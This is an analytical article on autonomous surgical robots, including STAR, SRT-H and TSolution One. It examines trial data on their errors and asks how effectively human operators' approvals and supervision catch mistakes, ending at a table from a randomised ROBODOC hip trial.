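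A robot that needs adjusting at four stitches in ten needs a supervisor at every operation, while one that finishes six operations in ten alone might need only occasional help. If adjustments occurred at random, the first robot's chance of completing 20 stitches without one would be less than 1 in 50,000.

Kim insisted that STAR could have done all the stitching unaided, and compared his team to "parents with a young child that was about to walk". If he was right, some of the adjustments were only precautions. The published figures don't separate these from necessary corrections, so they don't show how often the robot would have failed without help.

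Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington who took no part in the work, called it a breakthrough but pointed out that people had placed the markers. He also doubted that the task justified the equipment, because surgeons often staple bowel together in seconds. The team replied that the experiment was a proof of concept.

### How the 2022 system makes and follows a plan

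The version that Saeidi and colleagues tested works through keyhole incisions, with the bowel still inside the abdomen. This is harder for a robot, because breathing moves the tissue and the instruments have little room. One robot arm holds the suturing tool and another holds the cameras. A surgeon still finds and cuts the bowel and suspends the two ends from the abdominal wall, and a person tags the ends with drops of fluorescent glue, as Knowable Magazine describes. The rest goes as follows:

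1. The operator starts the planning sequence on a screen.
2. A neural network follows the glue markers and detects the pause at the end of a breath, when the bowel is still.
3. STAR projects a pattern of light onto the tissue and uses it to build a three-dimensional map.
4. Software generates two plans that run from marker to marker with stitches 3 mm apart. One of them adds stitches at the corners, where a join is hard to seal.
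5. Software filters out noise in the plans and predicts whether the tool would collide with the tissue.
6. The operator selects and approves one plan.
7. STAR places a single stitch, waits for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
8. STAR images the markers again. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, a message recommends a new plan, which the operator has to start and approve. Otherwise STAR suggests keeping the old plan and goes on to the next stitch.

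The 3 mm limit in the last step comes from the size of the tool. A larger shift is over half the size of the tool's jaw, so a robot following the old plan would put the next stitch in the wrong place.

STAR could not detect a faulty stitch, such as one where the needle missed its position or passed through one layer of bowel instead of two. The operator had to spot the error on a screen, shift the tool slightly using the controls, and have the robot repeat the stitch. The needle passes through the tissue in half a second, too fast for anyone to stop it, so a person can check only before the needle fires or after it has passed through.

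Several of these steps can produce a bad plan. In tests on artificial bowel, the neural network correctly detected the start and end of the breathing pause in about 92% of breaths. The older methods it replaced did much worse, but with errors in about 8% of breaths, STAR will still sometimes scan moving tissue, which blurs the map. The filter is meant to remove the faulty plans that result.

Saeidi and colleagues describe the filter in two ways. In their results, they write that unusable plans were discarded and replaced before the operator chose. In their methods, they describe a warning that appears when the predicted collisions pass a threshold, after which the operator decides whether to ask for a new plan. Under the first description, the operator has few errors left to find, while under the second, the operator is told where to look but can dismiss the warning.

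### Tests on artificial bowel

The team first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel. A moving platform imitated breathing, and the researchers shifted the tissue three times during each run to simulate the disturbances of real surgery. Each surgeon sewed both by hand with keyhole instruments and with a da Vinci remote-controlled robot.

| | STAR | Remote-controlled robot | Keyhole surgery by hand |
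|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 139 | 111 |
| Corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Average time (minutes) | 55.4 | 32.0 | 51.1 |
| Average spacing (mm) | 3.05 | 1.58 | 2.28 |
| Variation in spacing, relative to the average | 26% | 41% | 45% |

Saeidi and colleagues counted a correction when a surgeon inserted the needle and immediately pulled it out again, or when STAR's operator repositioned the tool. The operator did this 20 times in 118 stitches, so they report that STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. Twelve of the operator's corrections were at the corners. The operator's corrections moved the tool 3.1 mm on average, about the distance between neighbouring stitches, and 6 mm at most.

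STAR was significantly slower than the surgeons using the remote-controlled robot. Replanning and supervision, which those surgeons did not need, added almost 20 minutes per sample. Without that time, STAR would have taken about 36 minutes, close to the surgeons' 32. Most of the delay therefore came from having a person and a robot work together, although the team had also limited the robot's speed for safety.

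The 83% depends on the operator as well as the robot, because a bad stitch that the operator failed to notice would count as correct at the first attempt. Measurements made afterwards give some reassurance that few gross errors went unnoticed. STAR's stitches were on average 3.05 mm from the edge of the tissue, almost exactly the planned distance, and even its fairly shallow ones were deeper than the surgeons' average. But these measurements describe the finished seam, and the paper does not link them to particular decisions by the operator.

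### Tests on live pigs

STAR then operated on four live pigs, and a surgeon sewed one more by hand as a control. The team kept the animals alive for a week before removing the joined section of bowel and filling it until it leaked.

| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Time (minutes) | Leak pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 59.7 | 0.23 |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 55.6 | 0.12 |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 65.7 | 1.2 |
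| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 67.0 | 1.2 |
| Control, sewn by hand | 21 | 9 | 25.6 | 1.2 |

The operator corrected 29 of STAR's 86 stitches, so 66% were right at the first attempt, compared with 83% on artificial bowel. The surgeon who sewed the control pig got 57% right at the first attempt, so STAR did no worse on this measure. STAR took 62 minutes on average, more than twice as long as the surgeon. Planning took 8.5 of those minutes and supervision about 10.

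Saeidi and colleagues give physical reasons for the extra corrections. The pigs differed in size, which affected where the instruments entered and what they could reach. Gas leaked from the abdomen, the tool flexed, and swollen tissue did not always fit in its jaw. Closer supervision may also have contributed, since an operator who inspects every stitch will probably correct more of them.

The leak pressures are hard to interpret. The team stopped each test at 1.2 psi to preserve the tissue for the microscope, so the three joins that reached this pressure, two by STAR and the control, could have been stronger. STAR's other two joins leaked at about a fifth and a tenth of it. Saeidi and colleagues report an average of 0.69 psi for STAR, consistent with their earlier open surgery, and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on measures including leak-free joins. But none of the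 STAR pigs had a result near that average, and two did much worse than the control.

Those two pigs gained weight during the week, while the two with strong joins lost some, so a pig with a low leak pressure did not necessarily look ill. Microscopy showed no clear difference in healing between STAR's joins and the control. With only one control, it is impossible to tell how often a surgeon's joins would also have leaked at low pressure. All four STAR pigs survived, which is encouraging, but by the calculation for runs without failures, that result is compatible with a death rate of up to 53%.

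The team used so few animals partly for ethical reasons and partly because live operations vary so much that they preferred to make the main comparison on artificial bowel, where they could control the conditions. They could not use the da Vinci on pigs because the hospital allowed its use only on people. Some measurements, such as the spacing of stitches, are also impossible after a week of healing. The design was sensible, but the live results show only that the method can work and give little evidence of how reliably it does.

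Other accounts of the experiment tend to be more confident. Gizmodo quotes Axel Krieger, the engineer who leads the work, as saying that STAR is the first robot to "plan, adapt, and execute a surgical plan in soft tissue without human intervention". That is hard to reconcile with 29 manual corrections in 86 stitches. OR Manager's *Autonomous surgical robot makes strides in soft-tissue precision* (2025) mentions operations on animals and then reports that STAR placed nearly six stitches before needing a correction. That matches the rate in the artificial bowel, one correction for every 5.9 stitches, but in the pigs there was one for every three.

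*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance. It says that the robot spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did in the experiment on four pigs, but the team had measured the spacing on artificial bowel.

### More approvals for the live animals

The team used a slightly different system on the pigs than on the artificial bowel. To protect the animals and comply with animal-care rules, they gave the operator more to monitor and approve. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and had to approve each firing of the needle. The team also slowed the robot and reduced the number of plan options and replanning steps.

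Saeidi and colleagues do not report the new number of options. Since the system normally offered two, the operator may sometimes have had a single plan to accept or refuse. Each pig needed about three plans on average, so the operator approved around a dozen in the whole experiment, while the robot fired its needle at least 86 times.

This made the live operations less autonomous than the description of the system suggests. Because a person approved every stitch, the operations resembled the step-by-step supervision of 2016, even though the robot was now better at planning. When a mistake could injure an animal, the team gave the operator less choice between plans and added an approval immediately before the needle went in, which suggests they thought a human check would be most useful at that point.

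An operator who gives approval at that point can see the tissue in the jaw of the tool as it is now, rather than as it was when the robot made the plan. The operator only has to judge whether this needle, in this position, will make a good stitch, and can prevent the damage by refusing if it won't. However, the paper does not report how often the operator refused to fire, so the value of these approvals is plausible but unmeasured.

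### Which part was effective oversight?

The operator had several jobs, and the evidence for each is different.

| Operator's job | What reveals a problem | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plan | Software checks, then the operator's judgement | None reported |
| Starting a new plan after the tissue moves | STAR's measurement and message | The old plan is replaced, but the operator's contribution is unclear |
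| Approving the needle (live pigs only) | The operator's view of the tissue | Number of refusals not reported |
| Correcting a missed stitch | The operator's view of the tissue | 20 corrections on artificial bowel and 29 in pigs |

Correcting missed stitches is the only one of these jobs that the experiments show to be somewhat effective. The operator noticed errors that the robot could not detect and had it sew those stitches again. The robot waited, so the operator had time to act. Without this help, a third of the stitches in the pigs would have been different.

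Even here the catch rate is unknown, because the 29 reported corrections could reflect very different rates. If the operator caught 90% of the bad stitches in the pigs, there were about 32 bad stitches, and 3 remained in the bowel. If the operator caught only 60%, there were about 48, and 19 remained.

With only four animals, the leak tests do not settle the matter. STAR 1, the pig with the fewest corrections, had a weak join, and STAR 3, the pig with the most, had a strong one. The operator may have missed errors in STAR 1, or the stitches may have been good and the join weak for another reason.

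Choosing the plan was a real but narrow decision. Both plans used the same markers and basic spacing, and differed only in whether they added extra stitches at the corners. The choice might well matter, because most corrections on artificial bowel occurred at the corners. But Saeidi and colleagues do not report which plan the operators chose, whether they ever refused both, or whether the choice affected the result. The joins might have been just as good if a computer had always chosen the plan with extra corner stitches.

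Operators also approved some plans that were slightly wrong. Saeidi and colleagues list "small planning errors" among the causes of corrections on artificial bowel. The operators corrected these errors when the stitches failed. They weren't necessarily careless in approving the plans, since an error of two or three millimetres may be invisible in a plan on a screen and obvious once the tool is in position. But they caught the errors by watching the work, so a surgeon who approved the plan and then left would have missed them.

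STAR relies on the operator to notice a missed stitch, but it requests a new plan itself when the tissue has moved too far, so replanning depends less on the operator's attention. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) distinguishes systems in which the person decides when to intervene from those in which the robot requests help, and STAR combines the two. Leaving the decision to the person burdens them heavily, because they must monitor the robot continuously and predict what it will do next.

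A request from the robot is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, but it covers only problems the robot can detect. If STAR measured a 4 mm shift as 2 mm, it would suggest keeping the old plan, and the operator would have to notice the mistake without help. The operator's view was also two-dimensional. Saeidi and colleagues considered this sufficient because the robot did its own three-dimensional mapping. That is reasonable when the map is right, but an operator checking the map for a depth error has only a flat image to compare it with.

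### Why the experiments do not test the approver

The methods and results don't describe any case in which the researchers deliberately showed the operator a bad plan, so nobody can calculate how many bad plans the operator would catch. The operator may have been excellent at catching them, but someone who approved every plan without looking could have produced the same results, as long as they still watched the stitches.

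The researchers deliberately introduced one kind of fault by shifting the artificial bowel during sewing. This was a good test of the robot but not much of a test of the operator, because STAR was designed to measure the movement and recommend a new plan. An operator could respond correctly by following the recommendation, without noticing that anything had moved.

None of this is a flaw in the study as engineering. The team wanted to know whether a robot could sew moving bowel accurately, so they measured spacing, depth, time, corrections and leaks. These measure the performance of the robot, or of the robot and operator together. They are misleading only when someone uses them as evidence that a surgeon's approval makes the robot safe.

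### How to test the approver

A test of the approver could use the same software and screen, with surgeons who did not build the robot. Each surgeon would see plans made from recorded bowel scans. Most plans would be good, but a few would contain a serious fault, such as a gap in the seam, a row of stitches too close to the edge, or stitch positions based on a scan taken before the tissue moved. Some faults should be ones the software filter misses, since those are the ones a surgeon would face in practice.

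The researchers would count how many bad plans and how many good plans the surgeons refused. Sixty bad plans would be a reasonable start. If the surgeons caught all 60, they would probably catch more than 95% of faults of that kind.

The faults would have to be fairly rare, because surgeons who know that one plan in three is bad will check more carefully than usual. If one plan in 20 were bad, the test would need 1,200 plans. At three plans per operation, that would take 400 operations, so the test is practical only with recorded scans. They would also avoid the ethical objection to using more animals.

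Refusing a bad plan is useful only if it leads to a better result. To test this in a smaller number of cases, the robot could carry out the approved plans on artificial bowel, and researchers could compare the leaks with those from plans a computer had selected. If both groups leaked equally often, the surgeon's approval would be nominal for this task. A similar test could measure the approval before each needle firing by sometimes placing the tool so that it held only one layer of tissue.

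The test should also record when people step in and whether their correction helps. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) did this for a nonsurgical robot. Participants with different levels of experience watched the robot head for trouble and could redirect it. Novices intervened early, while more experienced people waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts steered it away from the points where it would fail, but novices and people with intermediate experience often sent it on unnecessary detours. Where people placed the points that redirected the robot depended more on the type of situation than on their expertise. A good result for one kind of fault might therefore not carry over to another, so a surgical test would need several kinds of fault as well as surgeons of varying experience.

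The question will matter more if STAR develops as its makers intend. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add a sensor that detects whether both layers of bowel are in the jaw before the needle fires, which would relieve the operator of one monitoring task. They also suggest that a future version could find, adjust and repeat missed stitches by itself. If the sensor works well, patients should benefit, because the check would no longer depend on an operator who can get tired or look away. But the operator would no longer do the monitoring that corrected errors in these experiments, and the main human check left would be approval of the plan, a check that nobody has yet tested.

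## SRT-H: a gallbladder robot that runs without approvals

STAR's operator was most useful when correcting stitches that the robot had missed. Axel Krieger, who leads the work on STAR, has since helped build a system that corrects many of its own errors and never presents a plan for approval. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. The system controls a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally operate from a console, and performed the central part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs.

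### How the robot learned

Engineers wrote the rules STAR uses to plan its stitches, but SRT-H learned by imitation. People operated the robot by remote control while computers recorded the camera images and the instruments' movements. Neural networks then learned which movements go with which images. Engineers call this kind of program a policy, meaning that it turns what a robot senses into its next action.

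*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 of these demonstrations, made on 34 pig gallbladders and lasting about 20 hours in all. Two research assistants performed them after training with a surgical resident. In some, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to recover. Krieger explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to anticipate the robot's mistakes to do this. SRT-H therefore learned to recover mainly from errors the team had thought of, and a supervisor may matter most for errors it had not.

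SRT-H has two policies. A high-level policy issues instructions in plain language, and a low-level policy turns them into movements. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the surgical camera.
2. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a signal for whether the robot needs to correct an error.
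3. If the signal is on, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me" replaces the task instruction.
4. The low-level policy combines the instruction with images from the surgical camera and two cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

### Clipping and cutting

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon first clears away tissue to expose the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The surgeon then closes each with clips, cuts it, and takes the gallbladder out. SRT-H does only the clipping and cutting, which Hansen and colleagues divide into 17 tasks.

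The robot grips the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to stretch the tubes. It then puts three clips on the left tube, which is usually the duct. The first goes near the bottom, the second close to the first, and the third near the top. After each clip, the robot returns to its starting position so that a person can load another. After the third, a person swaps the clip applier for scissors, and the robot cuts the tube and returns again. It repeats the clipping and cutting on the right tube, usually the artery.

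Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each without human intervention, apart from routine loading and swapping of tools. It still made mistakes, and ZME Science reports that it corrected itself an average of six times per operation. In one video on the team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier heads for both tubes at once until a new instruction redirects it to one.

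Kim and colleagues also tested versions of SRT-H that each lacked one part: the corrective instructions, the cameras on the instruments, some extra training of the high-level policy, or the division into two policies. They report that this division made the robot better at recovering from errors.

In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it was nearly 41% slower. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene. Supervision therefore caused some of the delay, as it did with STAR, and a faster version would leave the supervisor less time to intervene.

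Eight successes in a row are encouraging, but by the calculation for runs without failures, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31% per operation. Counting the 136 individual tasks instead lowers the upper bound to 2.2% per task. But each operation needs 17 successes in a row, so a robot that failed at 2.2% of its tasks would still fail in about 31% of operations.

The test conditions were also easier than real surgery, because organs outside the body do not bleed or move with the patient's breath. Hansen and colleagues left about 10% of the pig tissues out of the training recordings because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. In *SurgVIL*, a later study from Krieger's laboratory, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that policies trained only on artificial organs can fail when the tissue looks different. Adding videos of real surgery to the training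 helped considerably.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) suggests what serious failures might look like. It tested a single-camera version of SRT-H on a real robot and in a simulation that generates video of the robot's actions. In some simulated failures, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. Such failures might never happen on a real robot, but a supervisor would have to be ready for them.

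### Supervision without a plan

STAR's operator could inspect a whole row of planned stitches before the needle moved. SRT-H performs its tasks in an order known in advance, but it generates each movement from what the cameras show at the time, so there is no complete plan for an operator to approve.

This makes SRT-H hard to grade. It fits Haidegger's Level 3, where a robot completes large sections of an operation under supervision. Yang and colleagues' Level 3 requires a person to select or approve a strategy, and SRT-H doesn't offer a strategy to the surgeon. On their scale, it is closer to a very long Level 2 task.

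The supervisor can read the current instruction, override it in words, or stop the robot and take over. The Robot Report gives "grab the gallbladder head" and "move the left arm a bit to the left" as examples of spoken commands. Spoken commands are convenient because surgeons already talk to their assistants this way.

A supervisor has little time to correct the robot, because a new instruction comes every three seconds. If the supervisor needs two seconds to compare an instruction with the picture and two more to speak a correction, the robot will have been moving for four seconds, and another instruction will have replaced the wrong one. Spoken corrections can deal with a gripper that is drifting off target, but they may come too late to stop scissors that are about to close.

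A supervisor would also see many wrong instructions that do no harm. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy was right 97% of the time about the next step, 95% about whether a correction was needed, and 70% about which of 18 kinds of correction to make. If the 95% figure held throughout an operation, the signal for corrections would be wrong about once a minute. The robot still completed all eight operations, so most of these errors must have been harmless or soon put right. A supervisor would have to interrupt constantly to override every error, but one who learned to let them pass might also allow a dangerous one.

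Choosing the right instruction may not be enough either. *SutureBot* (2025) used a similar two-level design for stitching, and in one test a person gave the instructions in place of the high-level policy. The results were about the same, which suggests that the high-level policy chooses instructions well, but also that a person who only chooses instructions can do little about errors in the movements.

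Even a spoken "stop" command may depend on the software the supervisor is trying to stop. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026), an operator gave spoken instructions to a robot that moves a surgical camera. "Stop" was one of six tasks the policy had learned, and it worked in all 10 trials, while levelling the horizon worked in only 5. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, which is too high for an emergency stop. A surgical robot therefore also needs a stop control that bypasses the speech recognition and the policy.

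SRT-H could have approval gates with little disruption to the operation. A cut can't be undone, and the robot already pauses before each one so that somebody can fit the scissors. At that point a surgeon could check that the clips are closed and that the robot is about to cut the right tube. The operation has only two cuts, and the surgeon could take as long as necessary over each. The person who fits the scissors can already prevent a cut by refusing, but the procedure doesn't require that person to judge whether the cut is safe.

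### What an instruction leaves out

An instruction from SRT-H is better evidence of what the robot will do than an explanation written afterwards, because the low-level policy uses the instruction to generate the movement. If the screen shows "place second clip on left tube" when the first clip has fallen off, the supervisor knows that the high-level policy has not detected the problem. A corrective instruction shows that the software has detected an error and roughly what it will do about it.

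But the same instruction can lead to a good movement or a bad one. When the clip applier headed for both tubes, an instruction to clip the left tube would have been correct. The instruction does not specify the instrument's path, how deep it will go or how hard it will pull. "Move the right gripper away from me" specifies a direction, but not the distance or what lies behind the gripper.

The instructions also name the tubes by position, and "left tube" could describe either the cystic duct or the main bile duct. Mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it is one of the worst errors in this operation. People preparing the training tissue had exposed the cystic duct and artery and excluded specimens in which the two were hard to separate, so the policies learned from cases in which a person had already identified the tubes. In a patient, a surgeon would have to identify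 them before the robot started, and the on-screen instructions would not reveal a mistake.

A supervisor who relies on the text will therefore notice more easily when the robot chooses the wrong task than when it performs a task badly. To catch poor execution, the supervisor has to watch the instruments, which is harder while also reading a new line of text every three seconds.

### A copilot that leaves the task to the surgeon

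*How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, the 2026 proposal for a surgical assistant, also divides the work between two models, but the surgeon chooses the task. If the surgeon tells the forceps to pull back a flap of tissue, one model examines the tissue and the instruments and works out a direction for each instrument. Another model turns those directions into movement. The proposal deliberately keeps the assistant at Levels 2 to 3 and does not aim for Levels 4 and 5, partly because, according to the paper, such assistants cannot yet carry out a whole operation.

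Under this arrangement, a robot like SRT-H would wait for the surgeon to request each clip and each cut. That would be slower, and most of the requests would be routine because the order of the tasks hardly varies. Requiring a request before each cut would still be valuable, because the robot could not make an irreversible cut while the surgeon was looking elsewhere. But the surgeon would have no more control than before over how the robot made the cut.

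The proposed copilot could also show its reasoning, which SRT-H's short instructions do not. To avoid slowing the operation, it might show the details only when its confidence is low or when the surgeon asks. This would save the surgeon a lot of reading, but it would work badly when the copilot is confident but wrong, because the surgeon would have to suspect an error before asking to see the reasoning. The proposal reports no experiment on whether surgeons catch more errors when they can see the reasoning.

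### Learned policies in live animals

Krieger told Science Friday in July 2025 that his team's next step was to try SRT-H in live pigs. Other teams have since tested learned policies in living bodies, mostly with the surgeon still deciding what happens next.

Moving the camera is the least risky job to automate. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the surgeon's view throughout complete operations in live trials. It gave a better view than a human assistant did, and the work felt less demanding. A surgeon operating by hand is a fairly reliable check on this kind of automation, because they will usually notice a bad view at once.

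In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to hold bowel while a surgeon works on it. The surgeon points to a spot with an instrument, and the robot grasps the bowel there. It waits for the surgeon to grasp the other end before pulling the bowel straight. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on an artificial bowel and 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. In two of the three failures on pig bowel, it grabbed two loops at once. The team then made preliminary runs in live pigs, some of which failed because the robot misjudged depth when grasping. The surgeon's own movements trigger most of the steps, so the surgeon supervises the robot while operating, and nobody has to sit and watch it.

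Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, went further and let a policy cut living tissue. Their two-armed robot removed the appendix from three of four rabbits using electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with a high-frequency electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped it before the policy could act, and the team finished the operation by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

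A surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the policy and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also pressed a key to indicate which phase the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. Yee and colleagues had built software to identify the phase, but in the live animals its estimate matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the software's estimate had reduced successful approaches to the appendix from 81% to 25%. The policy therefore relied heavily on the surgeon's choice of phase. The cutting current had separate safeguards, including a lock that the operator controlled.

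Stopping a bad movement would have been harder. The policy completed the three operations in 34, 17 and 15 seconds, so a surgeon who looked away for five seconds could have missed a third of the shortest one. However, the policy never put more than slight strain on the points where the instruments entered the body. The only readings above the safety limit that day came while a person was controlling the robot remotely.

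Before each handover, the surgeon compared the instruments' position with the range in the training demonstrations. In two of the three completed operations, two of the six measurements were outside that range, and the surgeon handed over control anyway. Both operations went well, but two cases are too few to show whether the surgeon judged the risk correctly or was lucky.

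## Robots in hospitals that cut to an approved plan

Robots that cut bone by themselves have worked on patients since 1992, when surgeons first used ROBODOC. Its maker became THINK Surgical in 2014 and renamed the robot TSolution One. SRT-H generates its movements as it goes, but TSolution One follows a complete plan that a surgeon has approved, usually before the patient reaches the operating theatre. If approving a plan can be enough to keep a surgeon in control, it should be enough with TSolution One.

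### From the scan to the cut

*THINK surgical TSolution-One (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons at Singapore General Hospital use the TSolution-One robot to replace a knee. The robot mills the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone so that an implant fits over them.

The work begins with a CT scan of the leg, which software turns into a three-dimensional model of the bones. The surgeon can check that the model follows the outline of the bone and that landmarks, such as the centre of the hip, are in the right place. A mistake at this stage affects every later step. If an earlier operation left metal in the leg, the metal spoils the images and the robot cannot be used.

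The surgeon then fits a virtual implant to the model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. In an American trial of the robot, the manufacturer drafted each plan from the surgeon's usual preferences. The surgeon could change the implant's size, depth and angles, and had to formally accept the plan before anyone loaded it into the robot. Surgeons can review the plan without time pressure, but a CT scan shows bone far better than ligaments, so they approve the cuts without knowing how tightly the ligaments will hold the new joint.

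In the operating theatre, the surgeon opens the knee and connects the leg rigidly to the robot with pins through both bones. In a step called registration, the surgeon then touches a few dozen points on each bone with a probe, and the computer calculates where the bone lies in relation to the scan. If the computer rejects the match, the surgeon can touch the points again or stop using the robot.

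Finally, the surgeon starts the cutter and watches it, with a stop button within reach. An employee of the manufacturer is also there to control the robot and deal with technical errors. The robot can't tell bone from tendon, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of its path or stop it. Once milling starts, the surgeon can't steer the robot, only let it continue, stop it, or finish by hand. Liow and colleagues list as a limitation that the plan can't be changed during the operation. Afterwards the surgeon fits a trial implant and can loosen tight ligaments, but can't put back bone that has been removed.

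A newer Korean robot, CUVIS Joint, lets the surgeon revise the plan during the operation. *Gap Balancing Technique With Functional Alignment in Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Rajashekhar K T, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. After registration, the surgeon pushes the knee to each side with the leg both straight and bent, and the screen displays the gaps that the planned cuts would leave. In one example, the surgeon moved the thigh component down by 2 mm and the shin component up by 1 mm, which made the gaps equal at 10 mm. The surgeon has better information about the ligaments when approving the plan, but has to approve it while the patient is on the table.

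### Why bone suits an approved plan

Bone, unlike bowel, keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so a plan made a week earlier still fits. The surgeon can also put the plan aside, ask a colleague about it and come back to it.

The robot also cuts along a fixed path, which makes departures from the plan easier to spot. Future robots may not follow a fixed path. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate the cutting movements from scans, camera images and tracking data, and it had an average success rate of 86% on an artificial knee. Such a robot might adapt when the operation departs from the plan, which today's robots do poorly. But, as with SRT-H, the surgeon could no longer inspect the whole path beforehand.

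Robots that follow a fixed path are precise. In a randomised trial in Singapore, Liow and colleagues found that no leg in the robotic group was more than 3° out of alignment, compared with 19.4% of those done by hand. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, followed one surgeon's first 60 knee replacements with the CUVIS Joint robot. The surgeon's learning curve lasted 39 operations, but alignment was as good at the start as at the end, and 57 of the 60 legs were within 3° of straight.

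Patients have gained less than those figures might suggest. *Survivorship in robotic total knee arthroplasty compared with conventional total knee arthroplasty* pooled five studies of robots that cut by themselves. After ten years or more, 97.8% of the robotic implants and 96.9% of the conventional ones were still in place, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### How a good plan ends up in the wrong place

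A plan consists of positions on a scan, and the robot needs positions in the room. If p is a point in the plan, the robot sends the cutter to

q = Rp + t,

where R is a rotation and t is a shift. The computer chooses R and t so that the points the surgeon touched lie as close as possible to the surface of the scanned bone.

Every cut uses the same R and t, so an error in either one moves all the cuts together. If t is wrong by 3 mm, the robot will mill a correctly shaped seat for the implant 3 mm from where the surgeon approved it. An error in R moves a cut more the further the cut is from the centre of rotation. At a distance of 100 mm, an error of 1° moves the cut by 1.7 mm. The surgeon cannot catch registration errors by studying the plan before approving it, however carefully, because they do not change how the plan looks on the screen.

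The machines therefore have their own checks. TSolution One rejects a registration if the touched points fit the model badly. This should catch careless touching or a scan of the wrong bone, but it is less likely to catch errors that still produce a good fit. The shaft of the thigh bone is roughly a cylinder, so points touched only around the shaft would fit almost as well if the model were rotated about the shaft's axis. The surgeon also has to touch points on the irregular parts of the bone.

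The bone may also move after a good registration. TSolution One monitors the bones with attached probes and stops milling if they shift. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), a copy of the robot's US clearance file, describes two markers in the bone that let the team recover the registration afterwards. With CUVIS Joint, the team checks that the knee matches its virtual model before connecting the leg to the robot.

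Errors in the scan itself are harder to catch. If the leg turns between the hip and knee images and the software doesn't correct for it, points touched at the hip can match the model perfectly even though the model has the wrong angle between hip and knee. According to *Irregular rotation and shift of computer-assisted femoral stem implantation in THA* (2003), early hip robots relied on a bar fixed along the patient's leg to record movement during the scan, and surgeons had reported misplaced implants despite the makers' claims of accuracy.

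Recent safety reports show such checks both succeeding and failing. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, analysed 140 reports about joint-replacement robots and navigation systems. Unlike TSolution One, none of these machines mills bone by itself, but they also have to match a plan or a measurement to the patient's bone. In one case, somebody had assigned the scan to the wrong side of the body, and a mismatch at registration revealed the error before any cutting. In another, the surgeon planned to remove 9.5 mm of bone and the machine's validation flagged no problem, but the removed piece measured 13 mm. Eight of the 15 reports on an older navigation system described a wrong result, such as a poorly aligned joint, that the system had displayed as correct with no error message.

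### A waterjet and a laser

With AquaBeam, the prostate robot, the surgeon plans the cut during the procedure, so the plan doesn't have to be matched to an earlier scan. According to Lee and colleagues, the surgeon draws a treatment map using ultrasound and a camera inside the body, and a waterjet then removes the tissue on the map. The surgeon can compare the map with current images of the organ, but has less time to reconsider it. The prostate is also soft, so the map can become outdated if the tissue shifts.

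In laser eye surgery, docking the eye to the machine does much the same job as registration, because it puts the eye where the programmed sequence requires it to be. Gumbs and colleagues point out that the surgeon supervises the laser in real time. This would help if the eye slipped, but not if somebody had entered the wrong prescription, because the laser would carry out the wrong treatment as smoothly as the right one.

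Gumbs and colleagues also mention radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target inside the skull. Even an attentive supervisor can't see the tissue change, so almost all useful checking has to happen before the beam comes on.

### The ROBODOC hip trial

The best-known test of ROBODOC on patients is reported in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, by Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003). They randomly assigned 154 patients to have the thigh bone prepared for an artificial hip by the robot or by hand, and followed them for two years.

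| | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Switched to manual surgery | 13 (18%) | – |
| Average operating time (minutes) | 107 | 82 |
| Average difference in leg length (cm) | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Average tilt of the implant's stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or limping | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

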